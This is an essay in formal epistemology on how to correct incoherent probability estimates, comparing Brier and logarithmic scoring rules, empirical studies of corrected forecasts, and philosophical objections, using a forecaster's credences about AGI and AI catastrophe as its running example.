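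So we need an independent argument about averaging, and these arguments also conflict. Pettigrew argues for arithmetic averaging on the grounds that if coherent experts combine their credences in any other way, there is an alternative that they all expect to be more accurate. But arithmetic averaging can give different answers depending on whether the experts average before or after they learn something. The two people in our earlier example, who put catastrophe given AGI at 5% and 45%, get 25% if they learn that AGI will arrive and then average, but 9% if they average their outcome probabilities first and then learn it. Geometric averaging gives 17.2% in either order.

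The transfer also requires a reason to think that the order of averaging and correcting shouldn't matter. Pettigrew argues that if the order changed the answer, we would have to pick an order without being able to justify it. He considers the objection that the source of the incoherence might favor a particular order. For instance, if people formed each credence separately, perhaps we should average claim by claim before correcting. He finds this objection weak, because forming the credences separately is what caused the incoherence.

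All of this assumes that we minimize the divergence from the coherent forecast to the original credences, as the dominance proof requires. If we instead minimize the divergence from the original credences to the coherent forecast, every additive Bregman divergence leads to arithmetic averaging, and none matches geometric averaging. The AGI forecaster is also correcting only her own credences, so she could reasonably question whether the best way to combine a group's credences should determine how she corrects hers.

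### Choosing a rule for the decisions it informs

Credences also guide action, which suggests choosing a scoring rule on practical grounds. We score a credence by the quality of the decisions it would lead someone to make, averaged over the decisions they might face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein developed this approach from mathematical results that Mark Schervish published in 1989.

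Suppose a precaution would prevent all the harm from a catastrophe and would cost a fraction *t* of that harm. Taking it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is greater than *t*, so *t* is the decision threshold. Someone who skips the precaution and then suffers a catastrophe loses 1 − *t* more than necessary, while someone who takes it when no catastrophe was coming wastes *t*.

A person with credence *x* skips every precaution whose threshold is above *x* and takes every precaution whose threshold is below it. Let *m*(*t*) be the weight we give to decisions with threshold *t*, which reflects how common they are and how much is at stake. Adding up the avoidable losses gives

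penalty if the claim is true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t*,

penalty if the claim is false = ∫₀ˣ *t* *m*(*t*) d*t*.

If *m*(*t*) is 2 at every threshold, these integrals are (1 − *x*)² and *x*², which give the Brier score. If *m*(*t*) is 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], they are −ln(*x*) and −ln(1 − *x*), which give the logarithmic score. Joyce lists the same two choices of *m*(*t*), and one for the spherical score, but doesn't interpret them as weights on decisions.

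| Rule | Weight at a 1% threshold | Weight at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 101 | 4 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 2.83 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying a rule by a positive constant doesn't change which coherent credences are nearest. The Brier score gives equal weight to the 1% and 50% thresholds. The logarithmic score gives the 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of the 50% threshold, and the spherical score gives it less than half the weight of the 50% threshold.

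The function *m* is also the second derivative φ″, which determines how a small correction divides a gap among the credences. A credence therefore moves furthest where the fewest important decisions would change. Suppose one person's decisions about catastrophe mostly depend on whether its probability exceeds 1%, and another's on whether it exceeds 50%. For each person, we put 90% of the weight within half a percentage point of their threshold and spread the rest evenly from 0 to 100%, with the same total weight as the Brier score. We score the catastrophe claim with the resulting rule and the two AGI claims with the ordinary Brier score.

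The next table applies these rules to the three-claim forecast and to the earlier variant in which catastrophe is 0.5% and AGI without catastrophe is 39.5%. Both forecasts have a gap of 10 points.

| Stated probability of catastrophe | Brier correction | Threshold near 1% | Threshold near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 8.8% |

Having different thresholds is a reason to use different scoring rules, but it doesn't always lead to different corrections. When the stated probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, the two people need very different corrections. Raising it above 1% would change most of the first person's decisions, so nearly all of the correction falls on the AGI claims. The second person would act in almost the same way at 0.5% and 8.8%, so most of the correction can fall on the probability of catastrophe. When the stated probability is 5%,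 their corrections are identical, because a correction can only put the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 15%, and few of their decisions have thresholds in that range.

One objection is that this approach replaces accuracy with usefulness. Joyce describes a view on which a claim's importance has no bearing on how accurate a credence in it is. On that view, two people with the same credences and evidence are equally accurate, whatever decisions they face. A supporter of the practical approach can accept this but deny that the purpose of a forecast is accuracy in that sense. In their 2025 review, Waghmare and Ziegel similarly recommend choosing a rule to suit the application, because proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. They also note many proposed rules that focus on particular outcomes or parts of a distribution.

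An additive rule also cannot represent decisions that depend on several claims jointly. For example, a government's preparations for AGI might depend on the combination of when it arrives and how dangerous it is, and no set of separate thresholds captures that choice. The weights are hard to estimate when a forecast has many readers, who may face different decisions.

For a forecast with many readers, the Brier score corresponds to assuming that the readers' thresholds for acting are spread evenly over probabilities, and the logarithmic score to assuming that they are spread evenly over log-odds. The logarithmic score therefore gives about as much total weight to thresholds between 1% and 2% as to those between 50% and 67%, whereas the Brier score gives 17 times as much to the higher range. Many precautions against an AI catastrophe would cost only a small fraction of the harm they might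 prevent, so their thresholds are low. A forecaster who expects readers to be weighing such precautions has a practical reason to prefer the logarithmic score for the catastrophe claim.

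## How corrected forecasts have scored in practice

In five sets of real forecasts, making each person's credences more coherent reduced their average Brier penalty by between 9% and 19%. The dominance theorem guarantees a reduction when the same rule is used to correct and to score. The studies add the size of the reduction and some evidence from measures of accuracy that the theorem doesn't cover.

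### Correcting one person at a time

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked undergraduates to estimate the chances of simple and compound weather events. No student gave coherent answers. The researchers found the coherent distribution nearest to each student's estimates, and these corrected estimates were reliably more accurate than the originals by the Brier score.

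Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, studied panels whose members assess different but overlapping claims. Their method looks for the coherent forecasts with the smallest total squared distance from all the panel's forecasts. They tested it on forecasts that 47 MBA students at Rice University made about ten stocks for the third quarter of 2000.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006) used the same stock forecasts and four other sets. Rice students forecast economic indicators, basketball enthusiasts forecast events in two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners forecast local property prices and pollution. Each person assessed 10 simple claims and 24 that combined two simple claims, for example that one event would happen and another would not.

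Their method takes the credences in a compound claim and its two parts, moves them to the nearest coherent values by squared distance, and repeats this for all the compound claims until the credences stop changing. The result can still contain conflicts across larger groups of claims, but no step can raise the Brier penalty. On the individually corrected stock forecasts, the method gave an average penalty of 0.273, against 0.272 for an exact calculation and 0.276 for Osherson and Vardi's search. It corrected the whole stock panel in about ten seconds, while the earlier search took hours.

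The table gives the average squared error per claim. "Panel corrected" means that the method treated everyone's forecasts as one large set, which both averages the forecasts across people and removes conflicts among them.

| Forecasts | People | As stated | Each person corrected | Plain average | Panel corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
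| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The stock forecasters and the homeowners scored worse than that. Making their forecasts coherent improved their scores, but not enough to match 0.25.

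Predd and colleagues also measured accuracy by subtracting the average credence in false claims from the average credence in true ones. No theorem guarantees that correction increases this difference, but it did in all five sets. The difference rose from 6.4 to 10.9 percentage points among the stock forecasters and from 12.9 to 21.0 among the homeowners.

A likely reason is that people tend to overestimate the probability that two things will both happen. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone rates such a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Correction lowers the credence in the conjunction and raises the credence in the part. Since a conjunction is true only when both parts are, this tends to move credence from false claims to true ones, even if the forecaster knows nothing about stocks.

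The Brier correction should also improve scores because, for a claim and its negation, it averages two estimates of the same probability. If their errors are independent, averaging cancels some of the error. Predd and colleagues note that minimizing squared distance gives the most likely coherent forecast if we treat each stated credence as a coherent one plus random noise of equal size. The correction does much less to reduce errors shared by all of a person's credences, such as those caused by general optimism about the economy.

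### Averaging people

Plain averaging also guarantees a lower Brier penalty for the group. If two people give a true claim 0.9 and 0.5, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The penalty for their average credence, 0.7, is 0.09. So we can't learn from the table whether correction and averaging work, but we can see which lowered the penalty more.

Averaging gained more in four of the five sets, though only narrowly for the first basketball game. The exception was the stock forecasts, which covered 30 simple claims. Those claims can form 2,610 compounds of the kinds used, but the students made only 1,128 compound forecasts. Most of the compounds they forecast therefore probably had only one forecaster, which left nothing to average. The other sets had ten simple claims and 270 possible compounds.

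The gains from averaging and correction also overlap. Once people's forecasts had been averaged, removing the remaining conflicts reduced the penalty by a further 3% to 7% in those four sets, and by 14% for stocks. The AGI example has only one forecaster, so the column for individual correction is the relevant one.

Averaging has another weakness when people skip questions. In an example from Predd and colleagues, three people each assess two of three claims:

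| | First claim | Second claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | – |
| Bob | 60% | – | 40% |
| Chris | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

All three people are coherent, but the averages give a higher probability to both claims being true than to the second claim alone. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) addresses this case with a method that lets experts choose which events to assess. In tests on real forecasts, Predd, Osherson and Kulkarni report "competitive forecasting gains" over rival ways of combining experts. These gains reflect both averaging and coherence, so they don't measure what correction does for one person.

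### Giving coherent people more weight

A further step is to treat incoherence as a sign of unreliability and give more weight to coherent people. No theorem guarantees that they deserve it, so the question is empirical.

Suppose one forecaster gives a claim 70% and its negation 30%, and another gives them 60% and 70%. The Brier correction changes the second forecaster's credences to 45% and 55%. Averaging the two forecasts equally then gives the claim 57.5%, while giving the coherent forecaster twice the weight gives it 61.7%. The weighted forecast scores better than the equal average if the claim is true and worse if it is false.

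In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) tested weighting on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They found that corrected forecasts were significantly more accurate when the correction gave more weight to the more credible forecasts than when it weighted all forecasts equally. With so many estimates, however, even a small improvement could be statistically significant.

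In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Miller, Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people about the result in each state. Partisans gave their own candidate higher probabilities, but these biases balanced out when the forecasts were averaged, and the group's predictions were more accurate than those of Intrade, a prediction market. Correcting each partisan's credences for coherence would not have removed the bias, because coherent credences can favor either candidate. Bias was smaller among people with more education and numerical skill. If those people are also more coherent, that could explain why weighting by coherence helps. The advantage would then come from giving less biased people more weight rather than from correcting anyone's credences.

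The election forecasters answered many connected questions, so their incoherence could be measured. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) adapts coherence weighting to a single yes-or-no question by weighting each forecaster according to the coherence of their answers to related questions. *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson and Karvetski, 2013) describes an experiment that required only two additional judgments. This takes less work than keeping a record of each person's past accuracy, and it works before any question has resolved. But the AGI forecaster can't use it on herself, because a weight only matters relative to other forecasters' weights.

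### Squared distance or KL divergence

Few studies have compared squared-distance and KL corrections on real forecasts. Predd and colleagues used squared distance throughout, and say only that their method could be extended to other Bregman divergences. In *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, Jones (2011) corrects the same worked example using squared distance and binary KL divergence, but uses simulations to compare the errors of different algorithms.

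The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a word puzzle. Hess and Levine hide one letter of a word and predict it from two sets of letter frequencies, one based on the letters before the gap and the other on the letters after it. For EM*IL, these are some of the probabilities:

| Hidden letter | From the letters before | From the letters after | Binary KL | Reversed binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
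| A | 16% | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| B | 8% | 27% | 20% | 18% |
| E | 39% | 2% | 14% | 20% |

Binary KL gives E a low probability because one source gives it a very low one. The reversed form averages the two sources' probabilities, so that low value affects it less. Both correctly rank A first. Across the five-letter words in a list of 10,000 common English words, binary KL ranked the right letter first about 34% of the time and the reversed form about 33%.

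Hess and Levine didn't include squared distance, but we can infer that it would also have scored about 33%, because it merges coherent forecasts by averaging them, as the reversed form does here.

A difference of one percentage point is weak evidence for binary KL. The test counted only whether the right letter ranked first, so a method got no credit for giving that letter 60% instead of 30%. The letter frequencies also came from the word list used for the test. Most importantly, the test merged two coherent sources rather than correcting an incoherent one.

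### Language models

Researchers can easily measure a language model's incoherence by asking it thousands of connected questions. *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and co-authors, measures an inconsistency by how much a coherent correction is guaranteed to improve the score, which can be calculated before the questions resolve. Suppose a model gives a claim and its negation 60% each. Under the logarithmic score, moving both to 50% lowers the total penalty from 1.427 to 1.386 whichever is true, so the inconsistency measures 0.041.

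Paleka and co-authors found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. Like the comparison between coherent and incoherent people, this one is between different forecasters. A more capable model may be both more consistent and better informed, in which case making a weaker model consistent would not give it the missing information. To measure how much correction helps, we would have to score a model's answers before and after correcting them, then compare the gain with that from averaging the model's repeated answers to the same question.

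Coherence can also help reveal what a model believes. Hess and Levine discuss a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a simple classifier to read credences from a model's internal state. The training penalizes the classifier when its credences in a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, and for being indecisive. Hess and Levine show that the first penalty is twice the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast. They propose using binary KL instead and extending the penalty to many related claims and rewordings, but they do not test whether these changes make the credences more accurate.

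### Why the guaranteed gain can be tiny

Under the Brier score, the reduction that the theorem guarantees shrinks with the square of the gap. For a claim and its negation, it is half that square:

| Gap | Guaranteed reduction in Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.02 |
| 10 points | 0.005 |
| 2 points | 0.0002 |

For the three-claim forecast, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0033, or about 0.001 per claim. Individual correction in the five data sets gained between 0.021 and 0.061 per claim, roughly 20 to 55 times as much.

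Cruder conflicts can produce gains that large. In another example from Predd and colleagues, someone assigns 95% to one claim, 0% to a second, and 60% to both being true. The Brier correction changes the last two numbers to 30% each, which lowers the total penalty by at least 0.18, or 0.06 per claim. The AGI forecaster's numbers are much closer to coherent, so she should not expect the improvement that the students and homeowners got.

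Under the logarithmic score, the guaranteed reduction also depends on where the gap is. Someone who gives a claim 50% and its negation 48% is guaranteed a reduction of only 0.0004. With 1% and 97%, the gap is still 2 points, but the reduction is 0.0055, about 14 times as large. In the second case, the person has in effect given the claim both 1% and 3%, which differ by a factor of three.

### From quick questions to a one-off catastrophe

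Basketball games and financial quarters end soon, and researchers can then score many forecasts at once. They get only one result from a catastrophe that can happen at most once, and even a long series of safer questions could lead them to choose the wrong correction.

We can see this by scoring both corrections of the AGI forecast with the Brier score. The logarithmic correction has the lower penalty by 0.0076 if neither AGI nor a catastrophe happens, and by 0.0016 if AGI arrives safely. But if AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows, its penalty is 0.066 higher. A researcher who tested the two corrections on similar forecasts and happened to see no catastrophes would conclude that the logarithmic correction was better every time, even by the Brier score, because the data would lack the cases that could reverse that conclusion.

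A few catastrophes would not be enough to tell whether 8.3% or 6.0% is closer to the true frequency. We would need several hundred independent and comparable cases. With 470, the standard error of the observed frequency would be about 1.2 percentage points, half the difference between the two estimates.

Questions that resolve quickly can still show which credences people tend to get wrong. If forecasters usually overestimate the probability of conjunctions, for instance, a correction could give those credences less weight and move them further. Applying this to the AGI forecast assumes that people make the same mistakes about AI as about stocks and basketball. Basketball fans have seen how hundreds of games ended, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI.

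## Whether any correction is privileged

Suppose a precaution would prevent all the harm from an AI catastrophe but would itself do 7% as much harm. The AGI forecaster should take the precaution if she adopts the Brier correction, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 8.3%, but not if she adopts the logarithmic correction, which puts it at 6.0%. If she has no more reason to adopt one correction than the other, her decision depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

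The argument that no correction is privileged has three premises:

1. Each acceptable scoring rule has its own nearest coherent forecast.
2. None of the acceptable rules is the one correct rule.
3. A correction is privileged only if it is the nearest coherent forecast under the one correct rule.

The two corrections of the three-claim forecast support the first premise. The second is plausible, since each argument for a particular rule depends on an assumption that supporters of other rules can reject. The third is the hardest to defend, because a forecaster may prefer one correction for reasons that don't come from a scoring rule.

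### Bronfman's objection

Bronfman's objection to the accuracy argument starts from the same disagreement between rules, but it threatens a more basic claim, that the forecaster has to correct her credences at all. Joyce explains it by separating two conditions that might make credences defective:

- A single alternative dominates them under every reasonable rule.
- For each reasonable rule, some alternative or other dominates them under that rule.

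The dominance theorem shows only that incoherent credences meet the second, weaker condition. The three-claim forecast doesn't meet the first condition, because no coherent forecast dominates it under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The forecaster therefore risks a higher penalty under one of the two scores, whichever coherent forecast she moves to.

Joyce illustrates the worry with two theories of human well-being, both of which imply that for every American city there is a better place to live in Australia. One theory ranks Sydney above Boston and Boston above the desert town of Coober Pedy, while the other reverses that order. So there may be no Australian town that both theories rank above Boston.

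Joyce gives two replies. His first is that the Bostonian is still in an awkward position, because she knows that, whichever theory is true, some other place would suit her better. Australians at least know that the best places are in their own country. Similarly, a coherent forecaster knows that no other forecast is sure to beat hers, while an incoherent forecaster knows that, whichever reasonable rule is correct, some forecast is sure to beat hers.

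Second, he replies that the objection matters only if there is no fact about which rule is correct. If one rule is correct in each context, the two conditions are equivalent, even if nobody knows which rule it is. He compares this to ethics. If every plausible ethical theory implies that we should help people in need, then we should help them, whichever theory is true.

The comparison with ethics supports coherence better than it supports any particular correction. The ethical theories agree on what to do, and the scoring rules agree that the forecaster should be coherent. But the scoring rules disagree about which coherent forecast is nearest, so someone who doesn't know the correct rule still doesn't know which coherent forecast to adopt.

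### What "acceptable" might mean

Pettigrew defends a version of Bronfman's objection that starts from the question of what we mean when we call several scoring rules acceptable. He considers three possible answers and argues that the accuracy argument fails on each.

Perhaps one rule is correct, but we can't know which. The AGI forecaster would then be uncertain about the rule as well as about AI. If the candidates are the Brier and logarithmic scores, there are eight cases, one for each combination of a rule and an outcome. The Brier correction lowers her penalty in six of them and the logarithmic correction in seven, but no coherent forecast lowers it in all eight.

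She could give each rule a probability and average the two penalties. But the resulting correction depends on the scales of the two scores, as it does when she adds the penalties, and her uncertainty about which rule is correct doesn't determine how to convert between those scales.

Another possibility is that accuracy is vague. One forecast is then definitely more accurate than another only if all the acceptable rules agree. No particular coherent forecast is definitely more accurate than the AGI forecaster's in every outcome, so Pettigrew concludes that her forecast escapes domination. A defender of the accuracy argument could reply that, on each way of making "accurate" precise, some forecast still dominates hers. The question would remain whether that is enough to make her credences defective.

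Finally, each forecaster might be free to choose an acceptable scoring rule. Pettigrew grants that the accuracy argument would then succeed for anyone who had chosen, but he thinks requiring a choice is too demanding. If it is permissible to value accuracy in any of these ways, he argues, it should also be permissible to value it without choosing among them.

Pettigrew answers Bronfman's objection by requiring symmetry, which leaves the Brier score as the only acceptable rule. This answer works for people who accept symmetry, but supporters of the logarithmic score can reject that requirement.

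### One correct rule, or one rule per forecaster

If the Brier score were the one correct rule, the second premise of the argument against privilege would be false. But 8.3% would be the privileged figure only if the correct rule also weighted the three claims equally and applied to no others. A weighted Brier score can put the corrected probability of catastrophe anywhere between 5% and 15%. Someone who claims that one rule is correct therefore has to defend its weights and the list of claims it applies to, as well as its formula.

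On a more modest view, the forecaster is bound by whichever rule she accepts. If she has entered a tournament that uses the logarithmic score, she has a reason to adopt 6.0% that she wouldn't have if it used the Brier score. That correction is then privileged for her, though someone with the same credences and evidence who accepts a different rule could be bound by a different correction.

This answer works best when the forecaster commits to a rule in advance. Otherwise, she could compare the corrections under several rules and accept the rule that gives the result she wanted. For example, someone reluctant to raise her estimate of catastrophe could put a weight of 10 on that claim and report 5.5%. The answer also doesn't help someone who values accuracy without accepting a particular rule, which is the attitude that Pettigrew thinks is permissible.

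### What every rule agrees on

We might instead treat as binding only what holds under every acceptable rule. For the three-claim forecast, every additive strictly proper rule lowers the credence in AGI, raises the other two, and puts catastrophe between 5% and 15%. The forecaster would then be free to choose within those limits.

But moving to a forecast within these limits may not be an improvement, even though the nearest forecasts under all of these rules lie there. Every coherent forecast within the limits has a higher penalty than her original in at least one outcome under the Brier or the logarithmic score. The limits can also exclude a forecast that her evidence supports. If the chance of a claim is known, as in a case discussed below, correcting to the nearest forecast can change a credence that was already right under every one of these rules.

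### Criticizing a forecast without recommending another

Dominance might also show that a forecast is defective without showing which forecast should replace it. Joyce and Pettigrew agree on this point, and both reject the principle, which Pettigrew calls *Dominators*, that an incoherent person should move to one of the coherent forecasts that dominate hers.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* quotes a 2013 analogy from Joyce. Someone can say that Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok, in Antarctica, in every season without recommending Churchill's climate. Similarly, the Brier correction can be proof that the AGI forecaster's credences are worse than they need to be, even if it isn't the forecast she should adopt.

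Pettigrew argues that choosing a dominated option is irrational only if something that dominates it is itself undominated. His example has infinitely many options, numbered from 1. In one state of the world, each option is worth its own number. In the other, option 1 is worth 1, option 2 is worth 1.5, option 3 is worth 1.75, and later options come ever closer to 2. Each option is therefore worse than the next in both states. There is also a safe option, worth 2 in either state, which nothing dominates. Yet it seems reasonable to prefer option 1,000,000 to the safe option, since it is worth either a million or almost 2. The Brier correction meets Pettigrew's condition under the Brier score, because no forecast dominates a coherent one.

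If dominance is only a reason to criticize incoherent credences, and not a guide to replacing them, the argument against privilege is much weaker. The forecaster never needed a scoring rule to choose her correction, so it doesn't matter that different rules have different nearest forecasts. But this doesn't settle Bronfman's objection. Joyce thinks the objection depends on *Dominators*, while Pettigrew maintains that his version doesn't use that principle. They agree that dominance is no guide to which credences she should adopt, but disagree about whether it shows that she is irrational.

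### When the evidence supports a different correction

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012), in *An "Evidentialist" Worry about Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, raise the possibility that a person's evidence rules out every forecast that dominates hers. Suppose someone knows that a claim has a 20% chance of being true and has no other relevant evidence. She gives the claim a credence of 0.2 and its negation a credence of 0.7. The Brier correction adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.25 and 0.75, so her credence in the claim no longer matches the known chance. The right repair is to keep the 0.2 and raise the 0.7 to 0.8.

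| Forecast | Brier penalty if the claim is true | Brier penalty if it is false | Expected penalty, given a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated (0.2, 0.7) | 1.130 | 0.130 | 0.330 |
| Brier correction (0.25, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Known chances (0.2, 0.8) | 1.280 | 0.080 | 0.320 |

The Brier correction lowers the penalty by 0.005 whether the claim is true or false. Matching the known chances raises the penalty by 0.15 if the claim is true and lowers it by 0.05 if the claim is false. But because the claim is four times as likely to be false as true, matching the chances lowers the expected penalty by 0.01, more than any other correction.

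Under every additive strictly proper scoring rule, the nearest coherent correction in this example raises both credences, so changing the rule won't keep the first at 0.2. The forecast of 0.2 and 0.8 also can't dominate the original under any such rule, because raising only the credence in the negation always increases the penalty if the claim is true.

Konek discusses a starker version, in which someone knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads and gives both heads and tails a credence of 0.2. The Brier correction is 0.5 for each. Konek shows that moving towards it can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the person has to choose between these bets:

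| | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff, given a 20% chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Bold bet | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

With a credence of 0.2 in heads, she chooses the bold bet, which is the better one. Above 1/3, she switches to the cautious bet, so correcting her credence to 0.5 lowers her payoff by 0.8 on average.

Joyce replies that the person should weigh all her evidence, which supports 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. Konek adds that every strictly proper rule assigns these credences the lowest expected penalty, given the known chances. Someone who knows the chances can therefore find the right correction without choosing among the rules.

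Easwaran and Fitelson's worry partly remains, because the accuracy argument still needs a reason to think that evidence never supports incoherent credences. Known chances never do, since a 20% chance of heads comes with an 80% chance of tails. For evidence in general, Joyce relies on the principle, quoted by Pettigrew, that if one forecast dominates another, every consistent body of evidence supports the dominating forecast better. The example fits this principle, since the Brier correction has a lower expected penalty than the stated forecast, although the known chances do better still. But someone who thought that evidence could support 0.2 and 0.7 would reject the principle, so it won't persuade them.

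### Privileged by accuracy alone, or privileged at all

The coin example is a counterexample to the third premise of the argument against privilege. The forecast of 0.2 and 0.8 is clearly the right correction, although it isn't the nearest coherent forecast under any additive strictly proper rule. It would be the right correction even if no scoring rule were uniquely correct.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that accuracy alone doesn't privilege a correction, where "accuracy alone" means comparing the penalties in each outcome without considering how likely the outcomes are. A correction could still be privileged on other grounds, because a forecaster usually knows something about the likelihood of the outcomes, the quality of her evidence and the source of her mistake.

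If she knows nothing of this kind, she has several permissible corrections, and her decision about the precaution that costs 7% of the harm could go either way. She doesn't have to justify one figure as the only reasonable one, so she can say that her credences don't settle the decision. That is more informative than reporting 8.3% or 6.0% as if they did.

### Good evidence about the timeline, little about catastrophe

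Nobody knows the chance that AGI will arrive by 2040, but a forecaster may have better evidence for some of her credences than for others. Suppose the AGI forecaster studied the timeline carefully before settling on 50%, and her other two numbers are rough guesses. She has reason to keep the 50% and raise the other two until they add up to 50%.

| | AGI | AI catastrophe | AGI and no AI catastrophe |
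|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 50% | 5% | 35% |
| Brier, AGI free to move | 46.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| Brier, AGI fixed | 50% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Logarithmic, AGI free to move | 45.3% | 6.0% | 39.4% |
| Logarithmic, AGI fixed | 50% | 6.9% | 43.1% |

Fixing AGI at 50% modestly raises the corrected probability of catastrophe under either rule. It also removes the guarantee of a lower penalty. Under the Brier score, no coherent forecast that keeps AGI at 50% dominates the original. If neither AGI nor a catastrophe happens, the penalty on the other two claims is the sum of their squared credences. In a coherent forecast with AGI at 50%, those credences add up to at least 0.5, so their squares add up to at least 0.125. Her original credences of 5% and 35% already give 0.125, so her penalty in that outcome can't fall.

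The same is true of the logarithmic score. The penalty in that outcome falls only if the product of 1 minus each of the two credences exceeds 0.95 × 0.65, or 0.6175. If the credences add up to at least 0.5, that product can't exceed 0.75², or 0.5625.

So she has to choose between a guaranteed improvement and the credence her evidence supports. If she trusts the 50%, she should give up the guarantee. It protects her equally in every outcome, including those her evidence makes unlikely, and it was worth only 0.0033 under the Brier score.

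With AGI kept fixed, she still has to decide how much to trust each of two conflicting estimates. Her 50% and 35% imply a 15% chance of AGI with a catastrophe, while her direct estimate for any AI catastrophe is 5%. In this case, the Brier correction is halfway between the two. If she has a reason to trust one more than the other, such as a detailed argument that safety measures are likely to work, that reason should count for more than the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores.

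### Whether weights can represent evidence

Instead of holding her credence in AGI fixed, she could give it more weight. Suppose each stated credence equals some coherent credence plus an independent, normally distributed error. The most likely coherent forecast then minimizes squared distance, with each claim weighted by 1 divided by the variance of its error (the square of the typical error). If her typical error is 1 percentage point for AGI and 5 points for each of the other claims, the variances are 1, 25 and 25. Dividing the 10-point gap in those proportions gives 49.8% for AGI, 9.9% for catastrophe and 39.9% for AGI without catastrophe.

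These weights have a clear meaning, but weights are also commonly used to represent how much accuracy on a claim matters, and the two uses conflict. The AGI forecaster may care most about the claim she knows least about. Weighting by importance would then hold her credence in catastrophe near 5%, while weighting by strength of evidence would let it rise much further. A single weight can't represent both, so anyone who reports a weighted correction needs to explain what the weights mean.

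Giving each credence its own weight also ignores errors that two credences share. Suppose she calculated her 35% by taking 70% of her 50%. A 10-point error in the AGI credence would then add a 7-point error to the 35%. Suppose also that the error in the AGI credence, the additional error in the 35% and the error in the catastrophe credence are independent and typically the same size. The most likely coherent forecast is then 48.6% for AGI, 9.8% for catastrophe and 38.8% for AGI without catastrophe. Ignoring the shared error and weighting the claims equally would give the ordinary Brier correction, which puts catastrophe at 8.3%.

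We could choose separate weights that reproduce the 9.8%, but only after working out that figure some other way. The main danger in using weights to represent evidence is that a forecaster can adjust them until the answer looks right. Since suitable weights can produce any split of the gap, she is then relying on her judgment about the answer, and the scoring rule adds nothing.

The choice of rule still affects the correction if she first sets the weights by estimating how large her errors are. In the table above, holding her credence in AGI fixed amounts to giving it an unlimited weight, and the two rules still give different credences for catastrophe, 10.0% and 6.9%. But she would need a reason to trust those error estimates, and people rarely have a track record for one-off events such as the arrival of AGI.

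### The cause of the incoherence

Pettigrew allows that whether to average people's credences before or after correcting them could depend on why those credences are incoherent. The calculations may be too hard, coherence may not be worth the effort, or people may have considered each claim separately and never noticed how the claims were connected.

The same idea applies to an individual's correction. Suppose the AGI forecaster set her 5% credence in AGI with catastrophe two years ago, when she gave AGI by 2040 a probability of one in six and thought AGI had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. One sixth of 30% is 5%. She has since raised her credence in AGI to 50% and calculated a new credence of 35% in AGI without catastrophe, but forgot to update the 5%. The right correction is to change the 5% to 15% and leave the other two credences unchanged. The same would be true if she had meant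 to type 15% and left out the 1.

No additive strictly proper rule gives this correction, because every such rule changes all three credences. That is no reason to doubt the correction, because she knows which credence is wrong. Spreading the gap over all three makes sense when any of them could be wrong.

If she formed each credence separately, knowing the cause of the incoherence helps her less. She can still ask how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives, which she skipped before. Her answer may conflict with some of the three original numbers, but thinking about the connection between AGI and catastrophe can give her evidence that applying a formula to those numbers can't.

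### Moving part of the way

A forecaster with many connected claims may be unable to make all of her credences coherent, but a partial correction can still improve them. De Bona and Staffel (2017) prove in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, if the scoring rule is convex, additive and strictly proper, moving her credences any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent forecast makes them less incoherent and lowers the penalty in every outcome.

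The Brier and logarithmic scores are both convex, which means that the penalty at a point between two forecasts is at most the corresponding weighted average of their penalties. The nearest coherent forecast has a lower penalty than the original in every outcome, so any forecast between the two also has a lower penalty than the original in every outcome.

Early steps bring the largest gains. Moving halfway to the Brier correction changes the three-claim forecast to 48.3%, 6.7% and 36.7%. This halves the gap but achieves three quarters of the guaranteed reduction in penalty, 0.0025 out of 0.0033. Moving a tenth of the way achieves 19% of it.

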